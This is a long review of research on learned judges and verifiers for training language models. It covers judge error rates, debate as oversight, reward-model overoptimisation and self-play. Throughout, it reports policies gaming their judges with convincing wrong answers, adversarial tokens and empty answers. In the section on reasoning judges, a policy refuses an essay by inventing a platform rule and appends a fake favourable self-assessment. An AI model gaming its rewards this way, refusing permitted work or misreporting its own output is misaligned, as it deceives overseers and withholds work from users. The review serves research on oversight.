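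## Tests on labelled claims: how often learned judges reject false ones

Researchers test a judge by showing it claims they already know to be true or false and measuring how often it accepts the false ones. No policy trains against the judge during the test, so the result shows how it handles ordinary errors.

### Designing a test

Some testers plant errors in correct solutions, which takes little work and means they know where each error is. Others have experts mark solutions written by models. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Hard2Verify* because planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

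A judge can be too lenient or too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, describes a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of 500 competition problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A reward model for mathematics, tested on solutions with planted errors, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. Leniency usually does more harm in training because it rewards errors, while strictness only leaves some correct work unrewarded.

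Plain accuracy hides this difference. If 90 of 100 claims are true, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Benchmarks therefore often report a balanced F1 score,

2·t·r / (t + r)

where t is the share of true claims that the judge accepts and r is the share of false claims that it rejects. On a scale of 0 to 100, a judge that accepts everything scores 0 and one that tosses a coin scores 50.

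In a harder version of the test, the judge must identify the first wrong step in a faulty solution and report no error in a correct one.

### Mathematical steps and proofs

For Hard2Verify, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which had no short final answer to check. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 judges. The table shows five of them, with rates calculated from the two averages the paper gives for each judge. The calculation assumes that every judge did better on correct steps than on wrong ones, which is the pattern the paper describes.

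| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |

The weaker judges accepted nearly everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a mid-sized judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

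Judges scored higher on older benchmarks. ProcessBench, from 2024, also tests whether judges can find the first wrong step, but its problems are easier and mostly have a single final answer. A specialised step judge with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 and 2.5 respectively. The best judge on Hard2Verify, GPT-5, scored 69.7.

Giving a judge more time to reason helped. The balanced F1 score of gpt-oss-120B on individual steps rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model made almost no difference, as one would expect if the verdicts mostly contain the same errors.

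How easily a judge catches a mistake also depends on which model made it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own and one another's solutions, and the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, were the easiest for all three to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more mistakes in its own solutions than in the others'. As a policy improves, its errors may therefore become harder to detect, even if it was never rewarded for hiding them. A copy of the policy may also be a poor judge.

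*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as judges of 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts with PhD-level training marked the proofs, separating fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the judge's explanation also agreed with the experts'.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
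|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 27% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 61% | 32% |

If only a fifth of a policy's proofs were valid and GPT-5.5 judged them at these rates, 58% of the accepted proofs would be invalid. These rates probably overstate the problem for an ordinary batch of proofs, because the researchers selected proofs on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the figures may be out of date.

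Pandit and colleagues found that better solvers tended to be better judges, but this pattern is weaker here. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote valid proofs for 59% of the undergraduate problems and gpt-oss-120b for about 21%, yet the two accepted almost the same share of invalid proofs. A model's strictness in judging proofs seems to be partly separate from its ability to write them.

Developers can make a judge stricter through training or through the way they use it. Kong, Wu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter judge on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. The judge scored 82.1 on a held-out set, well above GPT-5.5's score. Requiring unanimity helps because invalid proofs are less likely than valid ones to pass every run. For example, if each run accepted 60% of invalid proofs and 97%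 of valid ones, and the runs were independent, all eight would accept 1.7% of the invalid proofs and 78% of the valid ones. Real runs share errors, so the actual benefit is smaller.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a similar approach on 21 research-level proofs, ten of them invalid. Standard judges repeatedly accepted invalid proofs, but an agent that had to establish each step separately found the fatal flaw in all ten. It also accepted eight of the eleven valid proofs. It rejected one of the other three because a condition in the problem technically allowed a zero, a case the human expert had ruled out without saying so. Ten is a small sample, and a judge that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

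### Errors in published papers

A full research paper is a harder test because the judge has to find one error among dozens of pages of sound work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used mathematics preprints whose authors had later corrected an error, so people who understood the subject had already missed these errors. Even with eight attempts per paper, the two judging methods tested missed about 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that did not match any of the authors' corrections. Some of these may be real errors that nobody has noticed, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

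In a related test called BrokenMath, researchers asked models to prove theorems that had been altered to make them false. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that the strongest model "proved" the false statement about 29% of the time. The test covers writing proofs rather than judging them, but it suggests why a model is an unreliable judge of its own work, since a model that accepts a false premise while writing a proof may also accept it while checking.

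### Length, tone and empty phrases

The errors so far were honest mistakes in the content. Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with correctness.

Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 comparisons between a better and a worse answer. Fifty were designed to expose a preference for length, 50 for formatting and 50 for a confident tone. Without further instructions, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer in only 28% of the formatting cases.

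Giving the judges a rubric, a list of criteria to apply, raised every average, to between 64% and 84%. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 36% to 75%, and gpt-oss-120B reached 94% on tone. With 50 items in each category, a difference of several points between two judges could easily be chance, but the improvement from rubrics is too large and consistent to be chance. The test measures which of two answers a judge prefers, so it doesn't show whether the judge would reject both if both were false.

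*Checking the Checkers* reports that judges sometimes accept a response containing no answer, only a single symbol or a stock phrase that would open a line of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are older models, and the review notes that larger judges are not reliably safer. The type of judge may matter more than its size. In another experiment the review covers, judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while judges trained only to output a score resisted them well.

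Adding judges gives limited protection. The same review cites a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. If the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation c, n judges provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)·c) independent ones. Nine judges are then equivalent to two independent ones when c is about 0.44, slightly above the 0.3 to 0.4 that Zhou measured.

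### Why debate might help

A judge that overlooks an error may still recognise it when someone points it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two copies of a system to point out each other's errors. Both copies answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which copy gave more true and useful information, and each copy is rewarded only for winning.

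Irving and colleagues modelled the proposal on the self-play of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. They describe AlphaZero itself as a debate in which the rules of Go are the judge. A novice can't evaluate a strong move, but can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can tell who won by counting the score. A verbal debate should likewise continue until the disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle.

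Debate favours the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false case, while the opponent only has to find one part that fails. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below 1,048,576. Bob asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If they add up to her total, at least one must be false, and Bob picks a false one for Alice to split again. After 20 rounds, she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to check the sums and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

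Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. They caution that the theorem is an analogy and doesn't predict how people and trained models will behave.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A small network trained to recognise digits from a few visible pixels was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. In the debate version, two players who could see the whole picture, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels, and the network chose between their claims about the digit. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures. Both players chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, using the network's verdict in place of a game result.

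The liar could choose misleading pixels but not invent them, so the judge received only true evidence. Most of the lies that still worked involved a few digits. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, probably because players could reveal only strokes, so an honest player had no way to show the gap that distinguishes the two.

### When an honest case is too long

Similar limits apply to arguments in words. Irving and colleagues observe that two players can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. They also worry that people may judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a debate about advanced mathematics might never reach a step the judge understands.

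Another objection is that the honest side might have to do too much work to make its case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory lets the honest player simulate a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra unit of size doubles the work, a problem of size 50 needs about a quadrillion steps. They designed debates that the honest player can win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, for example with the square of the size, even if the dishonest player can use exponentially many.

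An honest player can also lose to a false argument if neither player can find the flaw in it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, a name that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) traces to a December 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum. Suppose Alice offers a 100-step argument for a false conclusion, and one step is wrong, but neither player knows which. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false, but if he has to name the faulty step, he has a 1% chance of guessing it. The judge sees 100 plausible steps and an opponent who can't identify the error. In the prime example, Bob always knew which half was false, and the scheme fails without that knowledge. A 2025 variant called prover–estimator debate aims to reduce this risk, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

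### Experiments with debate

Early evidence for debate with language models looked strong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Without help, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After a debate, those figures rose to 76% and 88%. When judges instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, the figures were 54% and 78%. This arrangement, called consultancy, has become the usual comparison for debate.

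But the debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Much of the benefit may have come from these checked quotations rather than from better reasoning by the judge.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the source text, but on the other tasks its advantage was small at most. They warn that consultancy is easy to beat, since the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

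When the adviser could choose which side to argue, the judge found the adviser equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones, which is a good trade-off for training.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. They used 976 programming problems, with test suites to determine which answers were right, and 120 grid puzzles with known solutions. A stronger model wrote an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The wrong answers were the models' own mistakes. In three of the five model pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while the share of right answers it rejected was about the same. Debate made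 no difference in the other two pairings.

In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of repeating it. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked the answer for itself in 82% of the reviewed verdicts under consultancy, but in 31% when a critic took part. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but both conditions are easy to test before anyone relies on a judge.

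Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed hardly any verdicts. A second adviser arguing for the same answer didn't help either, at least on the programming problems. So in this setting the useful part of debate is one independent objection, such as an input on which the program fails. The long exchange in the 2018 proposal adds little.

Scientific facts are closer to an open domain. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the market for supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Judges picked the statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterward, and about half of them started with a false belief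 about the general topic.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while it was near 50% after consultancy. This is a real improvement, but the final figure is not far above chance. The five human experiments averaged about 100 participants each (507 in total), and 100 people guessing at random would score 58% or more about 7% of the time. When several people judged together and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

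Model judges started with more knowledge, and debate affected them less predictably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Discussion among copies of the same model can also spread errors. In such panels, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself, even when the right minority had been more confident. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

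The adversarial format of debate may make judging harder for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. Cooperating advisers with the same blind spot may also agree on a wrong answer, leaving the judge with no objection to consider.

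### Claims chosen because they pass

All these error rates are averages over a fixed set of claims, but a policy can produce answers outside that set. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent. If a policy writes 20 different wrong answers to a question and can submit any that the judge accepts, at least one will pass 64% of the time. The attackers that steered KataGo into rings exploited the same weakness.

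Searching for a judge's weaknesses is more effective than trying inputs at random. *Checking the Checkers* reviews experiments in which researchers searched a judge's own likely outputs for tokens that would make it accept a wrong answer. These tokens raised the false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats this as an upper limit, because more realistic additions to an answer produced rates of 27.5% to 58% with judges based on Llama, and at most 23% with those based on Qwen and Gemma. A test on a fixed set of claims would not have revealed which tokens worked.

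Khan and colleagues tested a mild form of this pressure by having a model write up to 16 arguments and keep the one that another model rated most persuasive. In consultancy, stronger selection made the judges less accurate, because it helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. In debate, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Selecting among 16 arguments is far weaker pressure than training on thousands of verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate kept a frozen judge accurate for longer under such training too.

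## Training against a learned judge while the truth is held back

To find out whether a judge stays accurate while a policy trains against it, researchers need to compare its scores with a measure of the truth that is kept out of training. They have used a second, stronger judge for this, or tasks with known answers.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the usual design. It tested how far a policy can train against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting human verdicts at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. The policy trained against a proxy, and the gold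 model scored the results without influencing the training.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

- d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling
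- d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

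Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A penalty on the KL divergence, which developers often use to keep a policy near its starting point, worked no better than stopping early. Direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same type of formula describes how their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rise and fall.

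Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either log M or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this rule closely. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 25%, so collecting more comparisons only slowly increases how much training a judge can withstand.

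In all these experiments, the gold model that represents the truth is itself learned. A falling gold score shows that the proxy and the gold model now disagree, but a rising one doesn't prove that the answers improved, because the two models may share an error.

### Rising acceptance at constant accuracy

Zhou avoided this problem by using GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose answers are whole numbers that a program can check. The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In each round of self-play, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then graded them itself without seeing the right answers. A direct alignment method then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou ran two rounds, repeated the experiment three times, and held back the known answers to 1,319 test questions as a check.

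Zhou also turned off the policy's reasoning mode and limited its replies to an answer and a short trace in a fixed format, to leave it plenty of room for error without changing the task. This kept its accuracy near 20%, although the same model solved 93% of the problems when Zhou had it work them out as a judge.

After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, up from 71.6%, but true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy didn't improve.

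The number of wrong answers barely changed, but they became more convincing to the judge. On a sample of 128 test questions, the original model, used as a frozen judge, accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% after one round. The newly accepted answers were neatly laid out but had arithmetic errors. They were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so the judge's known preference for length can't explain the result.

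To test whether the judge's reward was the cause, Zhou repeated the training with the same method and data but rewarded answers that matched the known ones. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then stayed the same, and accuracy rose by three points. This control shows that the policy had little to gain in so short a run, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is weak evidence that the judge held the policy back. The rise in acceptance, however, is strong evidence that the judge's scores became misleading.

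The effect was less consistent with another model family. When Gemma-3-12B served as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two, while accuracy stayed near 24% in all five. Llama-3.1-8B was stricter, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and the gap grew less.

### Wrong answers that convinced other judges

A policy that exploits one judge's quirks should have no advantage with a different judge. Zhou tested this by giving the Qwen policy's answers to judges not used in training.

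| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |

The last row shows a strict panel, yet at these rates only about 23% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 20% of all answers. These figures come from the mildest of the three runs. Across the three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

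The judges were poor to begin with, so some of their later acceptances may be errors they would have made anyway. But training also produced new errors. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three panel members newly accepted, 117 were on questions where none of them had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that convinced all three judges from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which Zhou had kept out of the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Accuracy didn't change. A policy that has to convince several similar judges at once seems to learn to exploit the weaknesses they share, which other judges of that kind also have.

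Selecting answers can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had the smaller Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, judge them itself and submit one that it had accepted. With one program per problem, the acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the true pass rate, which Zhou measured with hidden tests. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

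### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject any answer it was unsure of, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before grading, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout.

This comparison used the 128-question sample, which had about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is a single mistake. A larger test supports the result. When the judge solved all 1,319 questions without seeing the policy's answers, matching accepted about 1% of the wrong answers both before and after training, and 97% of the right ones.

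Zhou concludes that the judge could have detected the errors, but that seeing a finished answer made it more likely to agree. The experiments don't fully isolate this cause, because the acceptance rule changed along with the order of the steps. An answer was now accepted only if it matched the judge's own, whereas before the judge was free to give either verdict. In the runs with Gemma, the ordinary judge also had only 256 tokens for its verdict, while the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048 and its reasoning mode turned on, so some of the improvement may come from having space to do the arithmetic.

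Having the judge solve each problem on its own also worked as a reward. When Zhou repeated the self-play this way, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the new reward prevented the hacking but did not make the policy better at arithmetic.

Results on code were weaker, because two correct programs rarely match. The judge had to sketch a solution first and then compare the program with its sketch. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and 16 programs to choose from, this method reduced the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 38 points to 23. A judge of research proposals would probably resemble the coding judge more than the arithmetic one.

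### Where the gap stayed small

When Zhou let the policy reason step by step, it solved 84% of a related set of arithmetic problems before training, and self-play produced a gap of only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the policy answered 89% correctly, and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

These results agree with Zhou's bound on the gap, but they don't show that the judge became reliable. After the arithmetic self-play with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers, though Zhou ran this test only once.

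Developers most want self-play to help on tasks the policy usually gets wrong, where the bound allows the largest gap. Zhou's main experiment created that situation artificially by suppressing the model's reasoning. The code results are more natural, since the policy could reason freely and still failed most of the problems. The study is a single-author preprint on models of at most 14 billion parameters, and no one has shown how large the effect would be with a frontier model working at the limit of its ability.

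### Judges that reason before scoring

Letting a judge reason before it scores is an obvious remedy when there is no reference answer to match. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests such as writing an essay. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning, and then used each one as the reward for training three small policies.

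Every kind of judge eventually gave the policies very high scores. The gold judge's scores for the same answers depended on how the researchers had trained the smaller judge.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold judge before policy training | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | eventually falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | eventually falls |
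| 8B, reasoning, trained only on gold scores | 86.0 | eventually falls |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | keeps rising |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed set of answers but had opposite effects in training, so a test on labelled examples would not have predicted this. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

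The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge earned a high gold score, but its answers showed that reasoning had not solved the problem. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that the platform's policy forbade such essays. It then inserted text made to look like the end of its answer, followed by a favourable assessment of its own refusal and an invented rule against exactly this request. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy in all of them.

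The gold judge rewarded these refusals even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. GPT-4.1 was also fooled when it judged the public benchmark Arena-Hard. In the creative-writing part, it preferred the small policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy just above DeepSeek-R1. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 86% on those prompts by inventing extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's.

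This probably happened because a judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so answers that fool the trained judge also fool the gold judge. The outcome isn't inevitable, since the policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark. But the experiment shows that a stronger model's score is not an adequate check on the truth, because only reading the answers revealed that the policy had stopped doing the task.

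### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge usually has many flaws, and a policy may find only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges had an easier task than Zhou's because they were given the right answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. Even so, some accepted answers with no content, such as a single curly bracket.

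A policy can learn a trick only if it produces the trick by chance and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied how often a trick appears by how often the judge accepts it, and called the result exposure. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step. A trick that appears in 2% of them and passes 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The policy should learn the first trick sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

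They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same question. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy began to exploit a trick, and each time it was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have identified the trick in 6 of those 12 runs, and the policy's tendency to produce each trick would have identified it in only 2. For six later runs, the researchers chose pairs of tricks on which the measures disagreed and recorded their predictions in advance, and in all six the trick with the higher exposure was the one exploited.

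The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. GRPO gives an accepted answer more credit when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the judge accepts a fifth of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets a credit of 1.87. If it accepts 64%, the credit is 0.70. An answer that fools the judge therefore affects training much more when the policy rarely finds a right answer, which is another reason to expect exploitation on problems at the limit of the policy's ability.

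A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One verifier classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original model it was trained from. But it accepted the curly bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the policy's earlier training because they were otherwise extremely rare, appearing 19 times in 174,760 answers. Without planting, no exploitation occurred in 300 steps. The method also predicts only the first trick, and in several runs another with a higher false-positive rate later replaced it. Most importantly, this kind of audit requires a list of possible tricks, and it is hard to see how the researchers in the previous experiment could have listed the invented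 platform policy beforehand.

### Faulty tests that did little harm

Some faulty checkers seem to do little damage. The best evidence comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which compared weak and thorough tests for training models to write code. MBPP, a common set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model against the original tests and another against the additional ones, on the same 250 tasks, and repeated this with five random seeds. Before training, Zhang registered the main question and set 1.5 percentage points as the difference that would count as harmful.

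On new tasks, the copy trained with thorough tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the copy trained with weak tests, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. The weak tests had still rewarded some faulty programs. About 15% of the programs that passed them failed the thorough tests. Zhang examined these failures and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed because of time limits or defects in the additional tests.

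The share of wrongly accepted programs stayed about the same throughout training, even when training continued to twice its original length. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, and training seems neither to have removed them nor to have taught the policy to make more. Zhang also checked 16 programs per task before training and used the results to rank the tasks. This ranking closely matched where false positives later occurred, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

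Two other small models showed the same pattern. The study doesn't rule out harm from longer training or in larger models, but it is a useful counterexample to the idea that any flaw in a checker will eventually ruin the policy.

### A shortcut that works on every question

Moya and colleagues obtained the opposite result with a deliberately flawed checker. Their model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so a model that copied the hint would always pass the check with an incorrect answer.

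Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers added their audit-based correction to the training, 97.2% were correct if they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% if they audited a quarter of them.

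In both this experiment and Zhang's, the checker accepted the same wrong answers every time. But the errors in Zhang's study had little in common. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 of the wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were different, and a habit that helps on one programming task may not help on the next. In this experiment, copying the hint worked on every question, so each success made copying more likely on all of them. Wrong answers were also much more common at the start of this experiment. Copied hints made up half of the acceptable answers in the training mixture, whereas Zhang confirmed errors in about 7% of the accepted programs.

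Zhou's experiment is probably closer to Moya's in this respect. The judge already accepted most wrong answers before training, and a neat, confident presentation can make any arithmetic answer look better.

### Random and systematic errors

There is some evidence that a noisy judge is good enough if its errors are random. Zhang reports that Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning tolerates random errors at rates of up to 15% with little loss. Zhang also describes controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026), in which systematic false positives caused anything from an early plateau to complete collapse. The damage depended on which wrong answers the checker accepted, not on its overall error rate.

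If a checker reverses 15% of its verdicts at random and draws the errors afresh each time, a right answer earns 0.85 on average and a wrong answer earns 0.15. The right answer keeps an advantage of 0.70, so training moves in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker but needs more samples. Errors that recur on the same wrong answers don't average out, because each of those answers always earns as much as a right one.

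Gao and colleagues give a similar argument for scores. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then raising the proxy score by one point raises the expected gold score by

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of each apparent gain is real. The real gain is never negative, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score eventually fell in their experiments. The proxy must have had either a more extreme kind of noise or errors that the policy could exploit.

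Even random errors in the checker slow training when right answers are rare. If a policy is right 1% of the time and writes 16 answers to each question, a checker with 15% random errors accepts about 2.4 wrong answers per question and 0.14 right ones. The wrong rewards cancel out over many questions, but training then needs many more questions.

A learned judge's errors are unlikely to be mostly random, because it tends to give similar texts similar verdicts. A majority vote would remove most random errors, but voting barely helped on Hard2Verify.

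## Self-play runs that report gains in open-ended tasks

Several groups have trained language models by self-play on open-ended tasks and reported steady gains, even though a judge with systematic errors should eventually mislead the policy that trains against it. In each system, a challenger writes tasks and a solver learns to answer them. The systems differ mainly in where the solver's reward comes from.

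### A fixed reward model

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as both the challenger, which sets tasks, and the solver, which answers them. An existing reward model scores several answers to each task. As in GRPO, the solver's credit for an answer depends on how its score compares with the average for that task. The challenger's reward is the negative of that average, so it gains by setting tasks that the solver does badly.

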